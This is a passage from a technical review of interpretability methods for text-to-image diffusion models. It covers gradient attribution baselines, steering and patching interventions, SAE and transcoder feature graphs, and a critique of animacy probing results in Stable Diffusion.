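As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. The integral averages the score's sensitivity to entry *i* along this line, and the formula multiplies that average by the change in the entry. The attributions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the total change in the score. This property is called completeness. A word's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its vector's entries.

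Suppose a threat score is *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, where *x*₁ measures how much something looks like a knife and *x*₂ how high somebody is raising it. At *x* = (2, 3), the score is 6. The sensitivity to *x*₁ is *x*₂, and the sensitivity to *x*₂ is *x*₁:

| Baseline | Average sensitivity to *x*₁ | Attribution to *x*₁ | Average sensitivity to *x*₂ | Attribution to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
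| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |

Both baselines score 0, and both pairs of attributions add up to 6. The first baseline has no knife, so the knife and the raising get equal credit. The second already has something half like a knife, so the raising gets most of the credit. Both are valid answers to different questions, so an attribution means little unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

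A simpler method multiplies each entry by the sensitivity at the real input only. Here that gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the knife and 3 × 2 = 6 for the raising, for a total of 12, which is twice the score. Averaging along the path avoids this double counting.

### Choosing the score

The simplest score is the output of a linear probe on the text embedding, *f* = *w* · *x* + *b*. Its sensitivity to each entry is always that entry's weight, so the formula reduces to *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*), the weight times the difference from the baseline, and no integration is needed. But the vector at "path" may contain information about the snake, so a large attribution to that vector doesn't mean that the word "path" suggests danger. To attribute the score to the words themselves, the researcher has to start from their vectors before the text encoder mixes them, and the calculation from those vectors to the score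 isn't linear.

A probe's score on averaged denoiser activations can be divided exactly among image regions because, leaving out the offset, it is the average of the probe's scores at each position. If 3 of the 64 bottleneck positions score 40 and the rest score 0, the overall score is 120/64, or about 1.9, and all of it comes from those three. The resulting map shows where the information is stored, which may differ from where the property appears in the image, since self-attention could have carried information about the snake to a position on the grass.

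The score can also be the strength of an SAE feature. In a TopK SAE, a feature's strength jumps from zero to its full value when it enters the top *k*. The sensitivities along the path miss this jump, so the attributions don't add up to the change in strength. Using the feature's match before the TopK step as the score avoids this problem. The next section describes a related calculation that traces one feature to others.

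To find out what makes the finished picture threatening, the researcher can use a classifier's score for it. This covers everything the generator does but requires the most computation. The attributions also reflect the classifier's mistakes, such as treating every snake-like rope as a threat.

### Choosing the baseline for a prompt

An all-zero embedding is an easy baseline to use, but a generator may never have received one, so its response could be meaningless. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this argument about language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in masked words over repeated steps. They use the mask as the baseline because the model encountered it many times in training and learned to treat it as missing information.

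The nearest equivalent in an image generator is the empty prompt. Models that use classifier-free guidance are trained to denoise with an empty prompt, so its embedding is in their training distribution. This baseline also matches the difference between the conditional and unconditional passes that guidance uses.

Another option is a similar prompt, such as "a rope on a path". The attributions then explain why the picture is more threatening than one of a rope, which may be more interesting than why it is more threatening than a random picture. But they are only informative when the two prompts differ in several words. If only one word differs, the others don't change along the path between the prompts and get attributions of exactly zero. "Snake" then gets the entire difference, which the researcher could have found by subtracting the two scores.

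The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the latent image when replacing the prompt. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) masks the prompt at one denoising step but keeps the text generated so far. The same approach in an image generator would keep the partly formed latent image and replace only the prompt. At a late step, the latent image already contains most of the snake, so the attribution to "snake" could be small even though the word put the snake there. To measure a word's whole effect, the researcher has to replace the prompt from the first step.

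### The cost, and the path between prompts

Tang and colleagues rejected gradient methods for DAAM because a map for every pixel would need a separate backward pass for each pixel through every denoising step, or 262,144 passes for a 512 × 512 image. This objection doesn't apply to a single score, such as a probe's, because one backward pass gives its sensitivity to every word.

Passing the gradient through the whole generation still takes a lot of computation. With 50 steps and two guidance passes per step, each point on the path takes 100 passes through the denoiser, so 50 points take 5,000, plus the backward passes. It also needs a lot of memory because the backward pass uses the activations from every step. Attributing a score at one step, with the latent image fixed, takes one conditional pass per point but leaves out the earlier steps. One-step generation in SDXL Turbo avoids this omission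 and takes similarly little computation.

A harder problem is that most points on the path aren't real prompts. An embedding halfway between "a snake on a path" and the empty prompt may not match any sentence, and the denoiser wasn't trained to interpret it. The training that Madsen and colleagues describe includes both ends of their path, a masked word and a real one, but not mixtures of the two, although they describe the path as running through states that the model was trained on.

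The picture may also change suddenly along the path. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to the input produced very different images. Suppose the threat score rises from 0 to 10 within 1% of the path, when the picture switches from an empty footpath to one with a snake. The attributions should add up to 10. With 20 evenly spaced points, there is an 80% chance that none falls in that stretch, and the attributions add up to 0. If one does, they add up to 50.

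Researchers can therefore use completeness to check the calculation. They add up the attributions, compare the total with the actual change in the score, and use more points if the two differ. Aswal and Hudelot did this for 72 combinations of layer and step. With 1,000 points, the largest error was 0.8%, although their main analyses used only 12. Passing the check means the integral was calculated accurately, but the baseline may still be a poor choice or the path unrealistic.

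### Results on CLIP and diffusion language models

In their review of related work, Aswal and Hudelot cite studies that use diffusion models to construct better paths for integrated gradients and others that explain multimodal language models, but none that measure how the words of a prompt affect a generated picture. The results below come from CLIP and language models, so they show what the method can do but not how well it works on an image generator.

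CLIP scores how well a text matches an image. In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) used attribution to estimate how much each word of the text contributes to that score. They expected higher attributions for words that people find easy to picture. For the original CLIP, attributions had a correlation of 0.20 with ratings of how concrete a word is and 0.16 with ratings of how easily it brings an image to mind. Both correlations are weak, but the ratings describe words in general, and a concrete word can be irrelevant to a particular photograph.

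"Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions" describes a version of CLIP trained to distinguish descriptions, which replace an image for blind readers, from captions, which add information to it. The training confined this distinction to a small set of directions in one layer. The paper's most relevant method for animacy and threat is restricting the gradient to those directions. For a photograph of Jimi Hendrix, his name raised the overall score, but its attribution through those directions was negative, because names are less common in descriptions. A researcher could restrict the gradient to a probe's threat direction in the same way, to separate the words that make a picture threatening from those that merely match it.

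Aswal and Hudelot tested a diffusion language model on puzzles in which a chain of made-up facts leads to one of two answers. They used attribution to estimate how much each fact in the prompt contributed to the model's preference between the answers. The attributions concentrated on the correct chain whether the model chose the right answer or the wrong one, so the failures didn't come from relying on irrelevant facts. Similarly, an attribution concentrated on the snake wouldn't prove that the model had understood the snake as dangerous. Aswal and Hudelot treat their results as hypotheses to test with interventions.

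### Testing an attribution

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effect of changing the input and the change is of a kind the model was trained to handle. The simplest test of the first condition is deletion, in which the researcher removes words from the prompt in order of attribution, highest first, and records how quickly the score falls. If the attribution is good, the score should fall faster than when the words are removed in random order or in order of attention weight. In insertion, the researcher starts from the baseline and adds the words with the highest attribution first.

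Deletion and insertion tests can give different results for the same score. In the knife example with a baseline of (0, 0), deleting either the knife or the raising takes the score from 6 to 0, so each seems to account for all of it. Inserting either one alone leaves the score at 0, so neither seems to matter. The attributions of 3 and 3 are halfway between these results. A large gap between deletion and insertion suggests that the score depends on a combination, as threat often does.

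The deletion test can mislead in several ways. Deleting a word may rearrange the whole picture, so the researcher should average over many starting noises. If the test uses the same baseline as integrated gradients, it will favour that method over others. For image regions, covering an area with grey creates an unnatural picture, and the grey patch itself may change the score. The researcher can instead blur the area or fill it with plausible background, ideally trying both to check that the results agree.

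Liu and colleagues used word deletion to compare gradient methods on two datasets and six language models. Two of their own methods did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. Ranking methods this way would also be useful for image generators, because it doesn't require knowing the correct attribution beforehand.

A second test is to replace the model's trained weights with random ones and make the map again. The random network should receive the trained network's latent images, as in the equivalent test for probes. If the new map still outlines the snake, the outline came from the latent image or the design of the network, and isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Another useful test is to keep the trained network but replace the probe with one fitted to shuffled labels. If the maps for "threat" and for shuffled labels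 look alike, the method is probably marking whatever stands out in the picture.

The last test compares the map with known regions. Tang et al., Park et al. and Helbling et al. all used object outlines for this. The test works for a noun such as "monkey" because people know where the monkey is. It can fail for a probe, because a faithful map shows what the probe relies on, even if that is the wrong thing. If a threat probe has learned to detect tall grass, a map that highlights the grass is correct, but comparing it with an outline of the snake would count it as an error.

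To get around this, the researcher can make a probe rely on a known feature. They add a small red square to every threatening training picture and to none of the safe ones, fit a probe, and confirm that its score depends almost entirely on the square. A good attribution method should then highlight the square and not the snake. The equivalent for prompts is to add an irrelevant word, such as "Tuesday", to every threatening prompt. If a method still highlights "snake" when the probe relies on "Tuesday", it is showing what a person would expect to see and would not help find a real confound.

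## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A probe, an SAE feature or an attribution map can suggest that a denoiser relies on an "animate" direction when it draws a snake. To test this, the researcher changes the activation during generation and checks whether the picture changes as predicted. Different ways of changing the activation support different conclusions.

### Adding a direction

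The simplest intervention adds a direction *d*, of length 1, to the activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

The strength *α* sets how far the activation moves. A convenient unit is the gap between the average animate and inanimate activations along *d*. Moving a spoon's activation by one gap gives it roughly an animal's score without pushing it far beyond what the model normally produces.

A probe's weights are good for reading a property, but they can be the wrong direction to add to the activation to change it. Suppose one entry of the activation is animacy plus brightness, and another is brightness alone. The best probe for animacy has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels the brightness. Adding that direction would make the picture darker as well as more animate. If the pictures are matched for brightness, the difference between the average animate and inanimate activations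 is (1, 0), and adding this changes only animacy. Both directions are worth trying.

A few image positions can dominate such an average. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a handful of positions with activations about 100 times the median length, whose locations depended on the picture and the seed but not on the attribute under study. The study therefore dropped the 1% of positions with the largest activations in each picture. To confirm that the chosen block mattered, it also removed the block's whole contribution and regenerated pictures from the same seeds.

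If adding the direction turns statues into living animals, later layers respond to the direction, and adding it is enough to produce the property in those pictures. Chen and colleagues provide this kind of evidence by editing the position and depth of objects. Such a result doesn't show that the denoiser depends on the direction when it generates an animal without the edit.

### Removing a direction

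To test for dependence, the researcher can remove the direction from the activation by projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

This sets the component along *d* to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If animals average 10 along *d* and objects average 6, zero is far outside the normal range for either, and the edit may simply damage the picture. Setting the component to the overall average *μ*, here 8, is safer:

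*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d* − *μ*)*d*

If prompts for animals now produce statues or empty paths, the model needed the direction to draw those animals. If it still draws animals, the researcher should fit a new probe to the edited activations. An AUROC well above 0.5 would mean information about animacy remains along other directions. In a U-Net, cross-attention can also feed the word "snake" into later blocks, so the researcher may have to remove the direction from those blocks too.

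### Switching a feature off

An obvious way to switch off an SAE feature is to set its strength to zero and give the model the SAE's reconstruction. But this also puts all the SAE's reconstruction errors into the model. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) avoids this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change due to the chosen feature. For a feature with direction *f* and strength *s*, the edit is:

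*h*′ = *h* + (*γ* − 1)*sf*

Setting *γ* = 1 changes nothing, *γ* = 0 turns the feature off, and *γ* = 2 doubles its strength. Surkov and colleagues also edit the original activations directly, for the same reason. A negative *γ* pushes the activation in the opposite direction, perhaps to values the model never produces. Only *γ* = 0 tests whether the model needs the feature at its normal strength.

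### Copying activations between two generations

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run shifts the answer towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in that context.

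The researcher generates images from the prompts "a snake on a path" and "a rope on a path", using the same starting noise. They then generate the rope image again, replacing its activations at one layer and step with those from the snake run. The model produced the copied activations itself, so their size is realistic.

A full copy tests a place in the network, because it transfers the snake's colour, scales and position along with its animacy. To test a direction, the researcher copies only the component along *d*:

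*h*′ = *h*(rope) + [(*h*(snake) − *h*(rope)) · *d*]*d*

*Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) used patching to find the layers that control writing in pictures. It compared prompts for signs with different words and traced the writing to attention layers that contain less than 1% of the models' parameters. However, *ActErase* (2026) reports that patching whole feature maps often degrades pictures by disrupting unrelated content, so it replaces activations only in regions that seem relevant to the concept.

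Copying activations in both directions gives more information than copying in one. In the image example, copying from snake to rope tests whether the activation is enough to produce a snake, and copying from rope to snake tests whether the snake depends on it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copied in both directions in a language model, using neurons that distinguish AI-written from human-written text, and compared them with the same number of random neurons.

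*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) added another control by copying activations between two wrong answers to the same prompt, to test whether any change at all would alter the outcome. The equivalent for images is to copy activations from one snake picture to another. If the snake disappears, the copying itself is destructive, and a disappearance after copying from the rope would be weak evidence that the model uses what was read.

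### Why edits fail

An edit can fail even if the model uses the information, because the edit may be too weak or made in the wrong place. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both guidance passes, no stripes appeared, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it to the conditional pass alone.

Mazur and colleagues give more examples from FLUX.1 Schnell, using features from a method related to the SAE. Reversing the text features for "cat" during the first two of four steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while the same edit during the last two steps removed it from none of 36 pictures.

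They also tried to turn dogs into cats. Strongly reversing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures, but a cat appeared in only one. They had found another feature that was active on the word "dog" and seemed to inhibit the cat features. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, but reversing it together with the dog features, at lower strengths, produced one in 36.1% of pictures. A researcher who tested only the inhibiting feature could have wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

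The effect of editing a feature can also depend on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature in FLUX.1 affected pictures from the prompt "A cartoon" but not from "A person". They edited only the first five of seven steps, because editing every step left visible artifacts.

A failed edit is more informative if a related edit succeeds. Suppose copying a whole layer turns the rope into a snake, but copying only the "animate" component changes nothing. The researcher then knows that the place, the step and the guidance settings work, so the component alone probably isn't enough to produce the snake.

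### Why a successful edit can mislead

An edit can work even if the direction's label is wrong or too narrow. Mazur and colleagues compared two features for reflections in water and mirrors, one in layer 11 and one in layer 12. Reversing the layer 11 feature removed or weakened the reflection in 44 pictures, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of them. Reversing the layer 12 feature did so in 48 pictures, but the surface stayed intact in only 18. The layer 12 feature therefore seems to affect the surface as well as the reflection.

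A direction labelled "animate" might instead represent fur, eyes or motion. Adding it to the model's activations during generation from the prompt "a mug on a table" could produce a live cow, which would support the label, or a cow-shaped mug, which would suggest that the direction represents animal appearance.

### A full test of an "animate" direction

The researcher first fixes the direction, layer and steps using one set of categories, then tests them on other prompts. Twenty prompts would be reasonable, some naming an object and others leaving animacy open, such as "a creature or a statue in a garden". With ten seeds per prompt, each condition produces 200 pictures. Every condition uses the same seeds, so each edited picture can be compared with its unedited version.

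The researcher tests strengths of half a gap, one gap and two gaps in both directions. The share of animate pictures should rise steadily with strength. Mazur and colleagues showed why one strength isn't enough. They tried to move a red object across the picture by amplifying a feature for "right" and reversing one for "left". At strength 3, 98.8% of compositions stayed the same, and at strength 10 the object ended up on the right in 85%. Strength 30 degraded 59 of 80 pictures beyond recognition.

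Any large enough change to the activations may alter a picture, so the researcher repeats the test with 20 random directions at the same strength. If the animate direction is no better than the random ones, it has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. Random directions can be easy to beat because the activations may hardly vary along them. Directions fitted to shuffled labels and rescaled to the same length are a tougher control. Suppose animals appear in 20% of unedited pictures, 35% with the shuffled-label directions and 60% with the animate direction. Then only 25 of the 40 percentage points gained are specific to the animate direction.

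Another control uses a direction for an unrelated property, such as whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. This direction should change the setting more than it changes animacy, and the animate direction should do the reverse. The control tests whether any meaningful change to the activation would make animals more likely. The whole test needs 6,600 pictures if the researcher uses six strengths each for the animate and indoor/outdoor directions and one strength for the random directions.

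**Scoring.** People should judge the pictures without knowing which edit produced them, and should answer separately whether the thing shown is alive and whether it looks like an animal. In Mazur and colleagues' experiments, annotators labeled 4,099 pairs of pictures this way, choosing from fixed answers. In the experiments with three annotators, Cohen's *κ* between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

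A vision-language model can do the scoring more cheaply than people, but researchers have to check it against human labels on each question. Mazur and colleagues' model agreed with the human label on 94% of pictures when the question was whether a cat had gone, but on only 49% when the question was whether a baseball bat had become a plain stick. For one edit, the success rate was 87.5% when people scored it and 37.5% when the model did.

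*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) has a useful design for measuring unintended change. One set of questions covers the target property, the kind of subject, the style, the setting and the camera framing. A judge separately decides whether the picture is broken, comparing it with ordinary generated pictures so that a change of content alone doesn't count as damage. For local edits, researchers can also measure change separately inside and outside the intended region, as Xu and colleagues did when steering with D-Scope features.

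### Scoring with the same CLIP model

Scoring an edit with the CLIP model that supplied the direction is circular. Suppose a generator takes a CLIP image embedding *e* as input, and *t* is the CLIP embedding of the word "animal". Both have length 1 and are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 0.5*t* to *e* raises the similarity to 0.5/√(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.45, before the generator produces an image.

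If the generator's pictures closely match its input embedding, CLIP will also give the finished picture a higher "animal" score. This shows that the generator followed the embedding, but people may not see an animal. CLIP might respond to a furry texture or the printed word "animal", and the edit would then exploit errors that CLIP scores can't reveal.

The problem is smaller when the direction comes from a denoiser's activations, but it remains if CLIP supplied the labels or selected the best edits. Using a different CLIP-like model helps only partly, because it may have learned the same errors from similar captions. Human ratings of at least a sample are the best check.

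### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues tested SAE features on a larger scale with RIEBench, a benchmark for editing pictures during generation. Each test runs four-step SDXL Turbo twice from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". A segmentation program outlines the bunny and the pig. The model then generates the bunny picture again, with features from the pig added and, for most kinds of edit, features of the bunny subtracted.

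To choose the features, it calculates each feature's share of the total feature strength inside the pig's outline and subtracts its share inside the bunny's. The features with the highest differences are the most specific to the pig. It chooses from all four blocks with SAEs at once.

The prompts come from PIE-Bench, an image-editing benchmark. Surkov and colleagues took 50 examples from each of nine categories, such as changing an object, a pose or a colour. They kept those where both pictures showed what they should and the outlines were correct, leaving 20 to 47 per category and 296 in total.

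They compared SAE features with two alternatives. The first transfers individual neurons (each block has 51,200). The second, which they call steering, adds the block's entire output for the pig's region and subtracts its output for the bunny's region. They scored each edit by its CLIP similarity to the pig prompt and by LPIPS, which measures how much the picture changed from the original.

For a given amount of change, SAE features gave higher CLIP similarity than neurons or steering in every category except deleting an object, where the object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Surkov and colleagues present these results as curves, so there is no single figure for the size of the advantage. They also found steering highly effective, and the SAE edits approached it as they transferred more features. SAE features are therefore mainly better for partial edits, which move some of the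 pig's features and leave others.

RIEBench is good evidence that SAE features affect pictures, but it doesn't include random features as a control. It also depends on CLIP similarity, although SDXL Turbo's text encoders are CLIP models. SAE steering may also do worse against other baselines. On AxBench, a language-model benchmark, the SAE methods tested did worse than prompting and other simple methods, according to Xu and colleagues.

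The features selected in RIEBench often came from up.0.1 for colour and style, but rarely from mid.0 or down.2.1, although down.2.1 had strong effects in other tests. These counts don't measure how much each block contributed to the edits, because the selection depends on feature strength. The paired prompts may also share most of their composition, which would leave few differences for down.2.1 to encode. Transferring features from one block at a time would be a better test of each block's contribution.

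### DifFRACT: tracing which features drive others

Editing a feature doesn't show how the model computed it. DifFRACT, which Mazur and colleagues released in June 2026, traces that computation in diffusion transformers. Each transformer block contains an MLP, a nonlinear stage that processes every position separately. DifFRACT uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input using a sparse set of features, whereas an SAE describes activations at one point.

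For one prompt and one denoising step, DifFRACT fixes the attention weights, part of the normalisation and the set of active features. The input to a chosen feature then becomes a sum:

input to the feature − constant = sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and embeddings

Each earlier feature contributes its activation, multiplied by a weight, to a later feature. For example, a snake feature might receive 2.0 from the word "snake" in the prompt, 1.5 from a scales feature and −0.5 from a rope feature, for a total of 3.0. Repeating the calculation for each contributing feature gives a graph of which features contribute to which others. Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor.

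Mazur and colleagues made 80 graphs on FLUX.1 Schnell, covering 20 combinations of prompt and image feature at each of the four steps. On average, the text's share of the total contribution fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the fourth. This agrees with the failure of late edits to the cat features, and with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that control over layout is lost in later steps.

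Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graphs help to choose features for editing. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual colour, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for white. They reversed a "red" feature together with three others, selected in different ways, for eight prompts and 30 seeds:

| How they chose the three other features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
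|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour more often than co-activation did, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it destroyed fewer objects. Unintended change matters because an edit can remove a colour by destroying the object, which is mostly why only 0.8% of the contrast method's pictures still had a red object. On FLUX.1 dev, a vision-language model scored the graph at 81.9% and co-activation at 62.7%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph led by 65.7% to 41.4%, but it destroyed a third of the objects.

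These edits used a strength of −80, which reverses each feature and makes it 80 times as strong. They show that the features can change the colour, but not how much the model depends on them at their normal strength.

Mazur and colleagues did remove features at their normal strength in a separate test of faithfulness. For each of 86 graphs, they took 30 influential features, removed each in the original model and measured how much the other 29 changed. They then compared these changes with the graph's predictions using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly. The correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Earlier work on a language model reported 0.72 in a similar test. The median for image features was 0.64 on FLUX.1 dev and 0.57 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 0.69 on Schnell.

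The graphs predict fairly well which features have large effects on which others. But the test compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't confirm that a feature marked as inhibiting in the graph does inhibit. It also measures changes in other features, not in the picture, and the 86 targets came from an exploratory search.

The graphs are also incomplete. For image features, earlier features account for 46% of the sum on average, and error terms account for 30%. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what information attention carried but not why the model attended there. The transcoders cover the first 16 of FLUX's 57 blocks, and each graph explains one feature at one position and step, not a whole image.

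One of the failed edits may show a model not using information that can be read from it. Given prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX often draws the cat anyway. Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that were active on "without", so the negation was readable. Amplifying these features raised the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas reversing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 pictures. They conclude that the information about emptiness doesn't reach the image. That is plausible, but they amplified the features at only one strength, and a different strength or combination of features might have worked.

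### What each claim needs

"Present" is the easiest claim to support, because the embedding and starting noise may already determine whether the picture will show an animal. The other claims need more evidence:

| Claim about animacy | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| **Present:** the activations contain information about it in some form | A predictor of any kind beats chance on held-out categories, in pictures matched for confounds such as faces and backgrounds |
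| **Readable:** a simple tool can extract it | A linear probe or a few SAE features pass the same test; to credit the model's own computation, they must also beat the same tool on the model's input and on a copy with random weights |
| **Localised:** it is in a particular layer, step or image region | The tool works clearly better there than elsewhere on data that played no part in choosing the place; to claim that the place controls the picture, copying activations there must change animacy more than copying them elsewhere |
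| **Used:** the model relies on it to draw the picture | Removing or replacing the information, within its normal range, changes animacy on new prompts and many seeds, according to independent scorers; control edits of equal size do so much less, and the pictures remain otherwise intact |

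## How well animacy can be read

The most direct evidence on animacy in an image generator comes from Braunstein and colleagues, who probed the original Stable Diffusion for 229 attributes of everyday objects. Their probes show that attributes of living things are readable. The team also concludes that the model has "a strong understanding of animacy" from start to finish, and that this understanding comes from the CLIP text encoder, while the denoiser merely decodes it into a picture. Both conclusions go further than the probe results, and both are in doubt because of how the team measured error and labelled the pictures.

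### The ratings and the probes

The ratings are older than image generators. *Tracking neural coding of perceptual and semantic features of concrete nouns* (Sudre, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2012) used them to study brain recordings, and could consistently decode features related to animacy from those recordings. *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain* (Toneva, Stretcu and colleagues, 2020) describes the survey, in which crowd workers answered 218 questions, such as "Is it fragile?", about 1,000 nouns on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Each rating is the median of answers from at least three people. The version with 229 attributes also includes visual measures such as verticality.

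Braunstein and colleagues used each noun as a one-word prompt, such as "Bear", and generated 50 pictures from it. They recorded the output of each CLIP block, along with the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of the 50 denoising steps. They trained a separate ridge regression to predict each attribute from each recording. They split the nouns into five groups of 200 for nested cross-validation, so no test noun appeared in training. Each picture was a separate example for the U-Net probes, which gave them 40,000 training examples from 800 nouns. The CLIP probes had only 800 because CLIP's output is the same for all 50 pictures of a noun.

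To rule out chance, the human ratings of the test nouns were shuffled 2,500 times, and each shuffled list was compared with each probe's unchanged predictions. A probe passed if fewer than 5% of the shuffled lists matched its predictions better than the real ratings did.

### What 99.74% means

On the final latent image, 99.74% of the probes passed, which matches 1,142 out of 1,145. There was one probe for each attribute and test group. About 57 would have passed by chance, so the latent image does contain information about these attributes.

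The test is a poor measure of how much information there is about animacy. Shuffling changes only how well the ratings match the predictions, so a probe passes whenever the two correlate more strongly than they usually would by chance. With 200 test nouns, a correlation of about 0.12 is enough, which would account for little more than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

Braunstein and colleagues measured prediction error with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Averaged over all attributes, RMSE was lowest at CLIP's last layer. It was higher in the bottleneck, where it hardly changed from step to step, and highest at the U-Net's output, where it rose during the early steps and then levelled off. Animacy attributes had a lower error than the rest at every point, while visual attributes such as curviness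 had a higher one.

### Small errors on rare attributes

RMSE is in rating points, and it doesn't take account of how much the ratings vary. An attribute that almost every noun lacks is easy to predict with a small error, because a probe can guess "definitely not" every time. Suppose people give "Does it have paws?" a 5 for 50 of the 1,000 nouns and a 1 for the rest, and give "Is it alive?" a 5 for 300 nouns and a 1 for the rest:

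| Attribute | Nouns rated 5 | Probe | RMSE | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has paws | 50 | always guesses the average, 1.2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Is alive | 300 | explains 70% of the variation | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The paws probe has the smaller error even though it has learned nothing. These ratings are invented, but the problem also occurs with real ones. The probe for "Does it have feathers?", one of the animacy attributes, failed the shuffle test on CLIP's output in at least one group of nouns, as did the probe for "Is it a person?". Braunstein and colleagues explain that nearly all nouns have the same rating on these attributes. They left failed probes out of the averages, but that doesn't exclude an attribute that is rare and only slightly readable.

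The low error for animacy could therefore come from the rarity of paws, tails and beaks, or animacy may really be easy to read. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) probed image and language models for 278 attributes of 1,854 objects and scored the probes with F1, which gives zero to a probe that always answers "no". In older word embeddings, which are built by counting which words occur together, they found category membership easier to read than other kinds of attribute. Being an animal is a kind of category membership, so any decent text encoder should make it easy to read. Recomputing the Stable Diffusion results as *R*² would settle the question without new images.

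### What the animacy group contains

Braunstein and colleagues chose the 26 animacy attributes informally, by looking through the list. Eight are body parts, such as a tail, legs or a beak. Another eight concern movement, such as running, swimming or being fast. Only three are about having a mind: being conscious, having feelings and being smart. The 26 attributes don't include "Is it alive?" or "Is it an animal?", although the survey asked both questions.

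Of the five dimensions of animacy that Jozwik and colleagues separated, the group mostly covers animal appearance and mobility. Some of its attributes also apply to objects, since tables have legs, cars are fast, boats float and knives can cause pain. The group's average therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes living things from things that look or move like them. For example, most of these attributes would not reliably separate a cow-shaped mug from a cow.

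### Ratings of nouns, not pictures

All 50 pictures of a bear have the same animacy rating because people rated the word rather than the individual pictures. Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a set of labelled images.

Using ratings of words favours CLIP in the comparison, because the denoiser's activations vary with the starting noise and the ratings don't. Suppose both probes have a noun-level error of 0.8, but the denoiser probe's predictions also vary between pictures of the same noun, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its RMSE is then √(0.8² + 0.5²), or 0.94. Averaging the 50 predictions for each noun before scoring would reduce it to 0.80. Oneata and colleagues similarly average a vision model's embeddings over many photographs of the same object.

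Another, more basic reason to expect CLIP to do best is that the denoiser can't contain more information about a noun's rating than the embedding does, because the starting noise is unrelated to the ratings. With single nouns as prompts, the experiment could hardly have shown that the denoiser contributes anything.

### Entangled attributes

Braunstein and colleagues also tested whether the probes relate attributes to one another as people do. For each pair of attributes, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights and between the two sets of human ratings. They call a pair entangled if the similarity is unusually high or low compared with shuffled values. "Is it a predator?" and "Can it bite or sting?" would probably be entangled in people's ratings, since the same animals score high on both.

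The first column of figures in this table gives the number of principal components they tried for each kind of probe, which is also the number of weights in the probe. The others give percentages of all pairs:

| Probes on | Components tried | Entangled only in probes | Entangled only in ratings | Probes and ratings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 80–160 | 3.7% | 31.5% | 64.8% |
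| U-Net bottleneck | 600–1,100 | 10.1% | 19.0% | 70.9% |
| U-Net output | 1,550–1,950 | 20.2% | 4.0% | 75.8% |

They conclude that CLIP keeps related attributes apart and that generation mixes them up. This would matter for editing, because if the directions for "alive" and "has legs" overlap, editing along one would tend to change both attributes.

But the number of weights could produce the same trend. A cosine similarity has to exceed about 0.15 to stand out from shuffled values with 120 weights, but only 0.04 with 1,750. The test will therefore find more entangled pairs at the output even if the real overlap is the same everywhere. Using the same number of components for all three kinds of probe would make them more comparable. The last column also fits poorly with the claim that CLIP has the most human-like representation, because agreement with people is lowest in CLIP and highest at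 the output.

### Does the denoiser only decode?

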